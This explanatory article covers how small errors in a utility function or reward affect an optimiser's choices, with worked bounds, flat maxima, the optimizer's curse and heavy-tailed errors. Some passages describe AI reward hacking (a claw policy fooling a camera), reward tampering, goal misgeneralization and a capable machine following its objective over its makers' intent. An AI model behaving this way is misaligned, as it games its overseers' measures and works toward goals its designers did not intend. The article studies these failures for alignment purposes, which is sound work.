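# Small errors in a utility function: when they ruin the outcome and when they hardly matter

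## What an error in a utility function is

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe what a person prefers. Engineers use them to set a machine's goal, and call them objectives, scores or rewards. An optimiser is any procedure that searches the available options and picks the one with the highest number. Route planners and chess programs are optimisers, and so, more loosely, is the training process behind a chatbot.

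The utility function for chess is easy to write down. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), gives it as 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for everything else. Few goals outside games are this easy to specify. When people cannot write down or measure what they care about, they use a stand-in called a proxy. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, gives the examples of test scores for education and GDP for welfare. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, says that a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once somebody optimises it. Van Roy illustrates this old worry with the story of King Midas, who wished for a golden touch and lost his food and his daughter to it. He also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 urged people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

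An optimiser picks whatever scores highest, so a small error in its utility function can redirect everything it does. Yet people optimise slightly wrong scores all the time, often with fine results. Both claims are true because "small" means different things in each.

### Intended utility, objective, error and regret

In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the Stanford AI scientist Dorsa Sadigh recalls getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stalled in the street while safely avoiding a moving object. She said that anyone asked what they want from such a car will answer "collision avoidance", but that people turn out to have many other preferences.

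This toy version of her case uses invented numbers. Two features matter, each scored from 0 to 10: clearance (c), the distance the car keeps from everything else on the road, and progress (p) towards the destination. Passengers care about both equally, but the programmers, worried about accidents, put nine-tenths of the weight on clearance.

U = 0.5c + 0.5p

V = 0.9c + 0.1p

| Outcome | c | p | U | V | E = V − U |
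|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trip at normal speed | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.1 | −0.4 |
| Slow trip with constant braking | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.7 | +1.2 |
| Standstill in the street | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | +4.0 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The intended utility, U, ranks outcomes as the designers or users really would. The objective, V, is the function the optimiser maximises. The error function, E = V − U, is positive where the objective overrates an outcome and negative where it underrates one.

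The car chooses the standstill because it has the highest V. The smooth trip has the highest U of the available outcomes, at 8.5, and the standstill has a U of 5.0. The difference of 3.5 is the regret, which is the best achievable U minus the U of the outcome the optimiser chose.

The difference E = V − U is meaningful only when U and V share a scale, as they do in the table, because utility has no natural zero or unit. As Neth notes, decision theorists normally treat a utility function as fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it describes. Even on a shared scale, E affects the choice only through how it varies from one outcome to another. A car with V = U + 100 would have an error of 100 at every outcome, yet it would make the same choices as a car with U. *Misalignment from Treating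 Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) likewise measures how far a reward function has gone wrong in a way that doesn't change when the function is multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to it.

### Errors before the choice and errors after it

An error E in V can matter so much because the optimiser compares outcomes by V, which includes E. By U, the standstill is 3.5 points worse than the smooth trip. E adds 4.0 points to the standstill and subtracts 0.4 from the smooth trip, so by V the standstill is 0.9 points better.

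An error of the same size changes the report but not the outcome if it affects only a number read after the choice. Suppose the car chooses by U and makes the smooth trip, but a faulty feedback form then records 4.5 where the passengers meant 8.5. The number is again off by four points, but the passengers are home on time.

This holds only as long as nobody acts on the reading. If the manufacturer uses the forms to tune next year's software, next year's car will optimise partly for the faulty numbers, and the error will be back in V. Much of machine learning works this way, with the scores from one round shaping behaviour in the next. A separate term is therefore useful. Measured utility is the reading of an outcome's utility that a grader, sensor or evaluator returns, and it may differ from the utility itself.

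### Policies, rewards and reward models

A real car makes thousands of choices per trip by following a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the general setting, in which each policy gives every outcome some probability and a capable agent picks the policy with the highest expected score on its objective. When outcomes depend on chance, regret is a difference in expected U.

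A reward is a number attached to a single state or step, and the utility of a whole run is usually the sum or the average of its rewards. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect more reward. Programmers write some reward functions by hand. Others are reward models, which are networks trained on data to predict how people would rate an output. The reward model then serves as the objective in further training.

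Van Roy describes the common recipe for training one. Show a person two stretches of behaviour, h and h′, and ask which is better. Assume that the probability of choosing h depends on the difference between the total rewards R of the two:

P(h over h′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(h) − R(h′)))

An option whose total reward is one point higher than the other's then has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

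Even rewards that look more objective are proxies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic graders for mathematics usually skip the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that graders for code rely on unit tests, which never cover everything. The paper calls any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward a reward error, which in the terms used here is any outcome where E is not zero.

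Training moves a policy in small steps rather than straight to the top of V. In a simplified model of that process, Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall for a very long time around a mediocre answer that was initially more likely than the best one. An error that scores the mediocre answer too low can then speed up the rise in true reward. So an optimiser that simply takes the maximum is an idealisation, and Neth mentions a dispute over whether utility maximisation is a good model of AI systems at all. The idealisation is still useful because it describes the limit that optimisers approach as they improve. Optimisation pressure is how far the choice has moved from ordinary behaviour towards the top of V, measured for example by the number of options searched.

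### Four places where an error can enter

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. At each step the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Four quite different faults could spoil this setup.

- The objective: a programmer swaps the two terms, and the agent fills the goal area with rocks.
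- The measurements that feed the objective: the formula is right, but the camera takes pale rocks for diamonds, and the agent brings in pale rocks.
- The model of the world, meaning the agent's predictions of what follows from each action: the agent predicts that a diamond stops after one square when in fact it slides for two, so diamonds overshoot the goal.
- The planning, meaning the search through possible sequences of actions: the agent looks three moves ahead, the nearest diamond is five moves away, and nothing much happens.

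A fault in the camera has the same effect as a fault in the formula, because the number the agent maximises depends on both. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, where it only looked like it was grasping the ball. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent may itself alter the reward function or its input data, which they call reward tampering, so an objective that starts out correct may not stay correct.

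An agent can also acquire a wrong objective through learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people intended, from goal misgeneralization, where the system learns a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be wrong afterwards. The standard example of misgeneralization is an agent trained on a video game with a coin at the end of each level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the experimenters moved the coin, the agent could still get through the levels skilfully but headed for the wrong place. The reward for the coin was correct throughout, so V here has to mean the function the agent pursues, even if the designers wrote a different one.

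### Malfunction and wrong goals

*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI, draws a comparison with satellite navigation. If you type in the wrong address, the device will guide you quite well to the wrong place, but if its wires are in the wrong places, it will more likely just not work. The wrong address corresponds to a fault in the objective, and the faulty wiring corresponds roughly to a fault in the world model or the planning.

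Ngo and colleagues explain why. A planning agent uses one component to predict where each plan leads and another to score the outcome. Better predictions normally mean fewer mistakes, but they can make matters worse if the scoring component is systematically biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, if the car's planner is poor and overlooks the option of stopping dead, the car takes the slow trip, with a regret of 1.0. Repairing the planner raises the regret to 3.5.

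Marklund and colleagues (2026) consider an extreme case, a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps what it has today. If the agent acts at random, it will struggle even to get a change accepted. In their model, the agent does serious damage only if it is skilled and its reward function is wrong.

The division is not perfectly clean, because a systematic false belief can single out a bad option just as an error in V can. Suppose the car chooses by U, but its world model wrongly predicts that a standstill will clear at once, so that progress comes out at 9 instead of 0. The predicted utility of stopping is then 9.5, and the car stops in the street even though its objective is correct. However, the predicted progress fails to arrive, and an agent that pursues U does better by U if it corrects the prediction. Watching traffic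 can't show the car that a weight of 0.9 is wrong. Errors in the world model therefore tend to shrink as a system gains experience (if it survives its early mistakes), while errors in the objective have no such tendency.

This is also why a system can work flawlessly and still be wrong by its designers' standard. A mechanic who inspected the car from the table would find accurate sensors, sound predictions and a search that found the true maximum of V. The fault appears only when V is compared with U, and the car contains no copy of U to check itself against. According to *Superintelligence 12*, which summarises Bostrom, a clever enough machine might well realise what its makers meant and still act on the goal it has. Its knowledge of what they meant would be part of its world model, but its choices would follow V. Designers can try to make "what we meant" the objective, but then they have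 to specify that, and the specification can also contain errors.

### Four senses of "small"

The uniform error measures whether an error is small at every outcome. It is the largest absolute value of E over all the outcomes the optimiser can reach. For the car it is 4.0 on a ten-point scale, which is large. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), a paper on algorithms that learn which action suits which context, uses a closely related quantity, the "uniform misspecification level". The regret is at most twice the uniform error, so it is small whenever the uniform error is small.

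An error may be small on average, meaning that the mean size of E is small over some stated set of outcomes. This average depends heavily on the set. For the function V, it is 1.4 over the four rows of the table and about 0.4 over a log of a hundred ordinary trips, 97 of them smooth and three slow. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) averages over the situations that the policy itself brings about. Calculated that way, the average error of the same V is 4.0 for a car that always ends in a standstill.

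An error's size can also be measured by how far the weights are off. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the word misweighting for cases where the proxy and the true reward include the same considerations and differ only in how they weight them, such as commuting time against acceleration in a traffic simulation. The car's weight on clearance is off by 0.4. Some errors can't be sized this way, because the proxy measures a different quantity, or measures the right one over too narrow an area.

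Finally, an error may be small in the text of the specification. If the car's objective is written as w·c + (1 − w)·p, the bad outcome comes from one wrong character, a 9 where there should have been a 5. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note on the claim that slightly wrong values lead to a nearly worthless future, points out that putting a minus sign in front of a correct utility function is essentially a one-bit change and yields the worst outcome the optimiser can reach. It also acknowledges that small changes usually have small effects. For the car, a minus sign in front of U would make the collision the top-scoring outcome, with a regret of 8.5, the highest possible in this table.

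## Why an error that is small everywhere costs little

Of these four senses of "small", only the uniform one guarantees low regret by itself. If V is within e of U at every outcome the optimiser can reach, the regret is at most 2e.

### The 2e bound

Let a be the outcome with the highest U, and let b be the outcome the optimiser picks, which is the one with the highest V.

- V(a) ≥ U(a) − e, because V underrates a by at most e.
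- V(b) ≥ V(a), because the optimiser picked b.
- U(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because V overrates b by at most e.

Chaining these together gives

U(b) ≥ V(b) − e ≥ V(a) − e ≥ U(a) − 2e,

so U(a) − U(b), which is the regret, is at most 2e.

For example, suppose option A has a true value of 10, option B has a true value of 9.5, and e = 0.3. If V scores A too low and B too high, each by the full 0.3, the scores are 9.7 and 9.8. B gets the higher score, so choosing it loses 0.5, just under the limit of 0.6.

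The bound is tight, meaning that no smaller multiple of e would hold. If B's true value is 9.41, its score can reach 9.71 and beat A's 9.7, for a loss of 0.59. At 9.4 the scores can tie, and breaking the tie in B's favour loses exactly 0.6. Below 9.4, B can't win. An error of 0.3 can therefore make the optimiser choose a worse option only if that option is within 0.6 of the best.

Typical losses are below the limit, because a loss comes near it only when the errors on two options are at their largest, in opposite directions, and the options' true utilities are almost exactly 2e apart. Suppose the true gap between two options is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and V's errors always shift the comparison by 0.6 toward the worse option. V then picks wrongly in the 6% of pairs with a gap below 0.6, and loses 0.3 on average when it does, so the expected loss is 0.018 per pair. Halving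 the error would halve both the frequency of wrong choices and their average loss, reducing the expected loss to a quarter.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of options, so the limit is the same for ten options as for ten billion. Optimisation pressure can't push the regret past 2e as long as the error is within e everywhere. If an optimiser stops within, say, 0.1 of V's maximum, the limit rises by at most 0.1.

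The guarantee is nearly useless for the car in the previous section. The uniform error is 4.0, so the guarantee limits regret to 8.0 on a ten-point scale, while the actual regret is 3.5. Subtracting the error at the best outcome from the error at the chosen one gives a tighter limit of 4.0 − (−0.4) = 4.4. This limit also works for a constant error, such as V = U + 100, because the errors at the two outcomes cancel.

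### Errors that add up over many steps

An agent that acts over a long period collects a reward at every step, and small errors in those rewards could add up. Designers of such agents commonly use a discount factor g between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward t steps in the future by g^t. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, define the value of a policy as its expected total discounted reward, and its policy error as the shortfall from the best achievable value. Policy error is therefore the regret of a policy. They prove their theorems for errors in the agent's predictions, assuming exact rewards, but call the extension to approximate rewards routine.

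For errors in the reward alone, the 2e bound is enough. If each reward is off by at most e, the discounted total of a run is off by at most

e + ge + g²e + … = e / (1 − g).

A policy's value is an average of such totals, so its error is also at most e / (1 − g). If we treat each complete policy as a single option, the bound limits the regret to twice that error, or 2e / (1 − g).

With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the factor 1 / (1 − g) is 100, so each policy's value may be off by 1 and the regret may reach 2. This regret is 200 times e, but the totals are also 100 times larger than a single reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a perfect policy can collect 100. Dividing the regret by 100 gives an average loss of 0.02 per step, or 2e. This average gives more weight to early steps, and an agent may lose much more than 0.02 at one step if it makes up for it at others.

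The calculation changes if the error is in the agent's estimates of long-run totals. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate, for each action, the total reward that would follow from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards, then take the action with the highest estimate. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a chapter of course notes, proves that if these estimates are off by at most α, the loss is at most 2α / (1 − g). In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) slightly tighten a related guarantee from 1987, which they describe as showing that small errors in these estimates can't produce arbitrarily bad performance.

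The formula looks the same, but α is an error in a total. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between a good action that yields 1 and a bad action that yields 0, with g = 0.99. Always choosing the good action is worth 100, and choosing the bad action once and the good one ever after is worth 99. If the agent estimates these totals at 99.4 and 99.6, it takes the bad action. It faces the same estimates at every later step, so it takes the bad action every time and gets a total of 0 instead of 100, although each estimate is off by only about 0.6%.

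By contrast, if a reward error changed the value of every policy by at most 0.6, the agent could lose no more than 1.2. The reward error distorts the comparison between whole policies once, whereas a bad estimate distorts the agent's choice again at every step. The fault in the example is in the planning, and experience can correct it because the agent never receives the 99.6 it expects.

### Flat maxima

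Often the loss is far below 2e because the options form a continuum and U has a smooth peak. At the top of a smooth peak the slope is zero, so a small step away from it loses very little. If the best choice is x and the optimiser picks x + d instead, the loss is approximately

½ k d²,

where k measures how sharply U curves at the peak.

Suppose the best speed on some road is 50 km/h and the utility of driving at speed s is U = 10 − 0.01(s − 50)². Driving 1 km/h too fast lowers utility by 0.01, and driving 10 km/h too fast lowers it by 1, so a mistake ten times as large loses a hundred times as much utility.

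If the car's objective rewards speed slightly too much, say V = U + 0.04(s − 50), the error reaches 0.4 in either direction for speeds between 40 and 60 km/h, so the 2e limit is 0.8. V peaks at 52 km/h, where the loss is 0.04, a twentieth of the limit. With an error half as large, V would peak at 51 km/h and the loss would be 0.01. In this example, the slope of the error determines how far the peak moves, and the loss grows with the square of that distance.

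Decision analysts call this a flat maximum. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, treated it as a nuisance. Experimenters who study perception often pay subjects by results, to give them a reason to answer carefully and honestly. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards argued that whenever the response, or the cutoff used to choose it, lies on a continuum, subjects can move fairly far from the best choice with barely any change in their expected earnings. The two researchers wrote that others had already rediscovered this "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

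A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people earn most, on average, by reporting the probability they actually believe. A simple one pays 1 minus the squared gap between the reported probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 0.79 by reporting 70% and 0.78 by reporting 80%. An experimenter would like a stronger incentive to report accurately, but the small loss is reassuring for a designer who worries about a slightly wrong objective. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) makes a similar argument about statistical models, saying that if several perform about equally well, people can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

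### Wrong weights in prediction and in choice

Psychologists found striking evidence that wrong weights can be harmless when they tried to predict outcomes such as students' grades. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls such a model improper if its weights are not optimal, for example because somebody guessed them or set them all equal. For each of the five comparisons he reports, he and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 models with random weights, fixing in advance only whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction.

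The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the actual results, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new data | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades in Illinois, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
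| Grades in Illinois, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

On average, random weights at least matched the human judges in all five comparisons. Equal weights did better than random ones, and in three of the four comparisons that reported results on new data, they also beat weights that statisticians had fitted to past cases. Dawes explains this by the flat maximum, which means that weights near the optimum give nearly the same output as the optimal weights. Even fairly different weights produce similar scores. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80.

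The result holds only if people have picked relevant variables, given each one the right sign, and put them on comparable scales. Adding raw exam scores in the hundreds to grade averages below 4, for example, would make no sense.

A high correlation across a group of options doesn't guarantee a good choice of the best one. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) raises this objection to extending the equal-weights advice from prediction to decisions. An option that is worse than some other option in every respect can't win under any positive weights. Among the remaining contenders, options that do well on one attribute tend to do badly on another. With true weights of .75 and .25 and uncorrelated attributes, equal-weight scores correlate .89 with the true values, so they account for about 80% of the variation in true value. Among the contenders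 in one of McClelland's typical cases, they account for only 12.4%.

The utility loss in that case is much smaller than one would expect from the sharp drop in correlation. The contenders lie on a quarter circle from (1, 0), which is perfect on the first attribute and worthless on the second, to (0, 1). The true weights are again .75 and .25.

| Weights used | Option chosen | True utility | Share of the maximum |
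|---|---|---|---|
| .75 and .25 (correct) | (.95, .32) | .79 | 100% |
| .50 and .50 | (.71, .71) | .71 | 90% |
| .25 and .75 (reversed) | (.32, .95) | .47 | 60% |

If the true weights and the weights used are each drawn as an arrow, the share of the maximum utility achieved on a quarter circle is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Equal weights are about 27 degrees off and reversed weights about 53 degrees off. Doubling the angle multiplies the loss by roughly four, as expected near a flat maximum. The true value of the smaller weight is .25, but any estimate between .1 and .4 would have kept at least 95% of the maximum utility.

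The loss depends on the shape of the trade-off, though. Where the contenders lie almost on a straight line, a gain on one attribute brings nearly as large a loss on the other, and a slight change in the weights can move the choice far along the line. In McClelland's example, using equal weights when the true weights are .4 and .6 keeps only 88.7% of the maximum, and for other true weights equal weights lose up to 46.7%. Getting the order of the weights right helps a great deal here, since even a crude rule that puts all the weight on the more important attribute loses less than 10%.

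Dawes and McClelland both discuss the choice of handgun ammunition for the Denver police in the 1970s. The two main considerations were how reliably a bullet stopped an attacker and how likely it was to cause serious injury or death. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight these, so their research advisers weighted them equally. The advisers found a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping people and less likely to injure them, and the city adopted it. Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights.

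McClelland went back to the 80 bullets that the experts had rated and found that only three could rank first, whatever linear weights were used. With so few contenders, there is no smooth peak, and the choice jumps from one bullet to another as the weights change. If stopping effectiveness deserved a weight of .7, equal weights would pick a bullet with a utility of .45 when another had a utility of .70, a loss of 35%. Dawes's and McClelland's conclusions are compatible, because Dawes compares the chosen bullet with the old one and McClelland compares it with the best available. An objective with rough weights may clearly improve on current practice and still yield much less utility than the best option would.

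In another of McClelland's cases, the Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars on 11 weighted attributes. Equal weights picked a car that scored 59 points on the club's own scale, 13% below the best car's 68. Weights based only on the attributes' order of importance picked the same car as the club's exact weights. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (Weber, 2025) assumes that the weights are unknown and proposes decisions that are robust to this.

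The 2e bound covers all of these cases if the attributes have a limited range. If two attributes each run from 0 to 1 and their weights sum to 1, moving a weight by .25 changes any score by at most .25, so the regret is at most .5. In the quarter-circle example, the actual loss from equal weights is .08. But if an attribute can grow without limit, even a tiny error in its weight can produce an arbitrarily large error in the score.

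### Approximation and generalisation

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the 2e bound to argue that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. Maximising a proxy that is close to the intended utility everywhere gives nearly the best possible result, so if maximising a proxy goes badly wrong, the proxy must be far from the intended utility somewhere. Wentworth adds that in real cases the proxy works well within some region but stops being even a rough approximation well outside it.

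For example, while teachers teach as they always have, pupils with higher test scores have usually learned more. A school that spends the year drilling its pupils on old test papers is no longer teaching under those conditions, and its scores may overstate learning by a wide margin. The car's objective was likewise close to U on ordinary trips but far from it at a standstill.

The argument is sound, and it also helps diagnose failures. If an optimiser with a faulty objective has a regret of R, then V was off by at least R/2 at either the best outcome or the chosen one. The car's regret of 3.5 means an error of at least 1.75 at the smooth trip or at the standstill. If someone claims that a tiny error led to a disaster, the error must therefore be tiny in some other sense, such as a small change to the code.

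The thesis is much weaker as reassurance, because it applies only when the error is small at every outcome. In machine learning, a good approximation usually means a low average error on some set of data, which allows large errors at outcomes the data barely cover. The thesis also assumes that U has a definite value at every outcome. People may have no settled view of outcomes very different from any they know, and then there is no fact about how far V is from U at those outcomes.

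### What the bound leaves open

A small uniform error is sufficient for a small regret, but it isn't necessary. The proof depends only on how far V underrates the best outcome and how far it overrates the chosen one. The regret is therefore at most 2e if V underrates the best outcome by no more than e and overrates no outcome by more than e, however much it underrates the rest. For example, V could give a collision a score of minus one million, which would make the uniform error enormous without making the car drive any worse.

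Ávila Pires and Szepesvári make a related point about an agent's model of the world. They call the worst-case measure of error "unforgiving" and note that even the earliest bound of this kind, from 1978, requires the model to be accurate only in a very localised way. They add that most learning algorithms reduce some weighted average of the error rather than its maximum. But nobody knows before the optimisation which outcome the optimiser will choose, so the designer can't just check the two places where accuracy matters.

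The error also has to be small compared with what the optimisation could gain. Suppose e is 0.3, the present arrangement is worth 9.6 and the best alternative is worth 10, so a perfect objective would gain 0.4. An objective with errors of up to 0.3 might score the present arrangement at 9.5, the best alternative at 9.7 and a third option, truly worth 9.45, at 9.75. The optimiser would pick the third option and leave everyone slightly worse off than if it had done nothing. The regret of 0.55 is within the limit of 2e, or 0.6, but that limit is larger than the possible gain, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

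Finally, someone has to show that e is small without being able to check every reachable outcome. If the error is known to vary slowly, checking a grid of outcomes is enough, because the error can't grow much between neighbouring points. But with ten features and ten levels of each, the grid has ten billion points, and a person judging one per second would need more than three hundred years.

Random sampling takes less work than checking every outcome, but it doesn't bound the largest error. If 3,000 outcomes drawn at random all have an error below e, we can be 95% confident that no more than about one outcome in a thousand exceeds it. Out of ten billion outcomes, ten million could still have errors of any size, and an optimiser that searches for the highest score is far more likely than a random sample to find the ones that V overrates.

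## How search finds the places where the objective is wrong

The harm from a low average error depends on how the error is spread over the options and how many of them the optimiser searches.

### Two errors with the same average

Suppose the options' true utilities, U, follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). An optimiser draws N options at random and picks the one with the highest V. If the objective is perfect, so that V = U, and N = 1,000, the winner's U averages 3.24.

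Suppose one faulty objective adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every option, while a second is exactly right for 9,999 options in 10,000 and adds 10 to the remaining one. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, because 0.1² = 0.01 and 10²/10,000 = 0.01. By mean absolute error, the second looks about 80 times better, at 0.001 against 0.08.

The noise hardly matters, because it lowers the winner's average utility by only 0.5%, however many options the optimiser searches. The score V has a variance of 1.01, of which the utility U contributes 1, so an option's utility is on average its score divided by 1.01. The winning score averages 3.24 × √1.01, so the winner's utility averages 3.24/√1.01, or about 3.23.

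The rare flaw affects one option in 10,000, so a search over N options has a 1 − 0.9999^N chance of including at least one flawed option. That chance is 9.5% for 1,000 options and 63% for 10,000. A flawed option scores around 10, while the best sound option scores between 3 and 4, so the search almost always picks a flawed option if there is one. The true utility of that option is 0 on average, the same as for an option picked at random.

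| Options searched | Chance of meeting a flawed option | Average U, perfect objective | Average U, rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Results partly recover at the bottom of the table because a very large search includes many flawed options and picks the best of them. A search of a million options includes about 100 flawed ones, so it does as well as a search of 100 options with the correct objective. This only works because the flaw adds 10 to an option's score whether the option is good or bad.

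### The optimizer's curse

Even if errors are unbiased, meaning that they neither overrate nor underrate any option on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth 0, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

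The general proof is short. Let a be the truly best option and b the one with the highest estimate.

- V(b) ≥ V(a), because b won.
- The average of V(a) is U(a), because the estimate of a is unbiased.
- U(a) ≥ U(b), because a is the best option.

So on average V(b) is at least U(a), which is at least U(b).

The gap between V(b) and U(b) is disappointment, which is different from regret. In the example, regret is zero because the analyst had no better option. Disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of their disappointment figures, but the pattern still held.

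Their remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1 and an estimate v has noise of variance s², the adjusted estimate is v/(1 + s²). When every option has the same noise, the adjustment scales all the estimates equally, so the analyst makes the same choice but expects less from it. When the noise differs, the choice can change. For example, an estimate of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 2.4, and an estimate of 4 with a noise standard deviation of 2 becomes 0.8.

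The analyst needs to know roughly how much true values vary. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates this spread from the whole set of options. According to a statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping one from the following year both use this method.

The optimizer's curse starts to reduce actual utility when some estimates are noisier than others. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer’s curse* simulates a trader who wants to sell at the best moment in a month. A computer predicts the profit at randomly chosen moments, and its predictions are noisier for later moments. More predictions would steadily raise the trader's average profit if there were no noise, but with the noise they lower it, eventually below what a random choice would earn, because the highest prediction comes more and more often from the noisy end of the month. When the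 trader assumes that profit follows a smooth curve with one peak, and that very high peaks are unlikely, average profit rises with the number of predictions again, even though none of the curves the trader considers exactly matches the simulated process.

A reward model's errors are fixed once training ends, but a different sample of human ratings would have put them in different places. In that sense, the model is a single draw from a noisy process. Even if the training method scores every outcome correctly on average across samples, the network it produces from one sample will overrate some outcomes, and the optimiser will tend to pick one of those.

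### Light and heavy tails

How much harm this does as the search grows depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this by keeping only the options whose score V = U + E exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold and tracking the average U of the remaining options.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx), and light-tailed otherwise. Normal and bounded errors are light-tailed. Power-law errors are heavy-tailed, such as those where the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x³. If the error is independent of the utility, the outcomes are as follows.

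| Error | Utility | Average U as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or bounded | No upper limit | Rises without limit |
| Exponential tail | Normal | Rises to a fixed level and stalls |
| Heavy-tailed | Tail much lighter than the error's | Returns to the baseline, the average over all options |
| Heavy-tailed | Tail much heavier than the error's | Rises without limit |

Kwa and colleagues prove the results for normal or bounded error and for a heavy-tailed error with a lighter-tailed utility. Swapping U and E in the heavy-tailed proof gives the last row. A short calculation shows why average utility stalls when the error is exponential. If E exceeds x with probability e^(−cx), an option of utility u passes a threshold t with probability e^(−c(t − u)), so it is e^(cu) times as likely to pass as an option of utility 0. This ratio doesn't depend on t, so raising the threshold further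 doesn't increase the advantage of high-utility options. For a standard normal U, the average utility of the options that pass settles at c.

The shape of the tails determines how a very high score usually arises. If real utility and error are both standard normal, a total of 6 made of 3 and 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as one made of 6 and 0, so a high score nearly always contains some real utility. If both densities are instead proportional to e^(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, a total of 100 made of 100 and 0 is about 60 times as likely as one made of 50 and 50. One component then supplies nearly all of a high score, and that component will be the error if the error has the heavier tail.

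In that case a high score carries almost no information about utility. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and an option passes if its score is above 100. An option with a utility of 2 needs an error above 98, and an option with a utility of 0 needs one above 100, so the better option is only 6% more likely to pass. With a standard normal error and a threshold of just 10, the better option would be about 80 million times more likely to pass.

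Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that an option's utility gives no information about how badly V misjudges it. Kwa and colleagues say that this seems to be false in practice, and they show that the good result can fail under one natural weakening of the assumption. Let U be standard normal, and let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options whose utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. If every option had this noise, the average U at a given score would be a fifth of that score, so it would rise without limit. But when the exceptional options have no noise, most options with very high scores are ordinary ones. To pass a threshold of 10, an exceptional option needs a true utility of at least 10, which has a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴, while an option with a utility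 close to 1 needs an error of about 9, which has a probability of about 3 in a million.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average U in this example as 0. It should be 1, because among the noisy options, those with a utility near 1 need the smallest positive error to reach a high score. With either limit, true utility stops rising, and removing errors from the best options has made the outcome worse.

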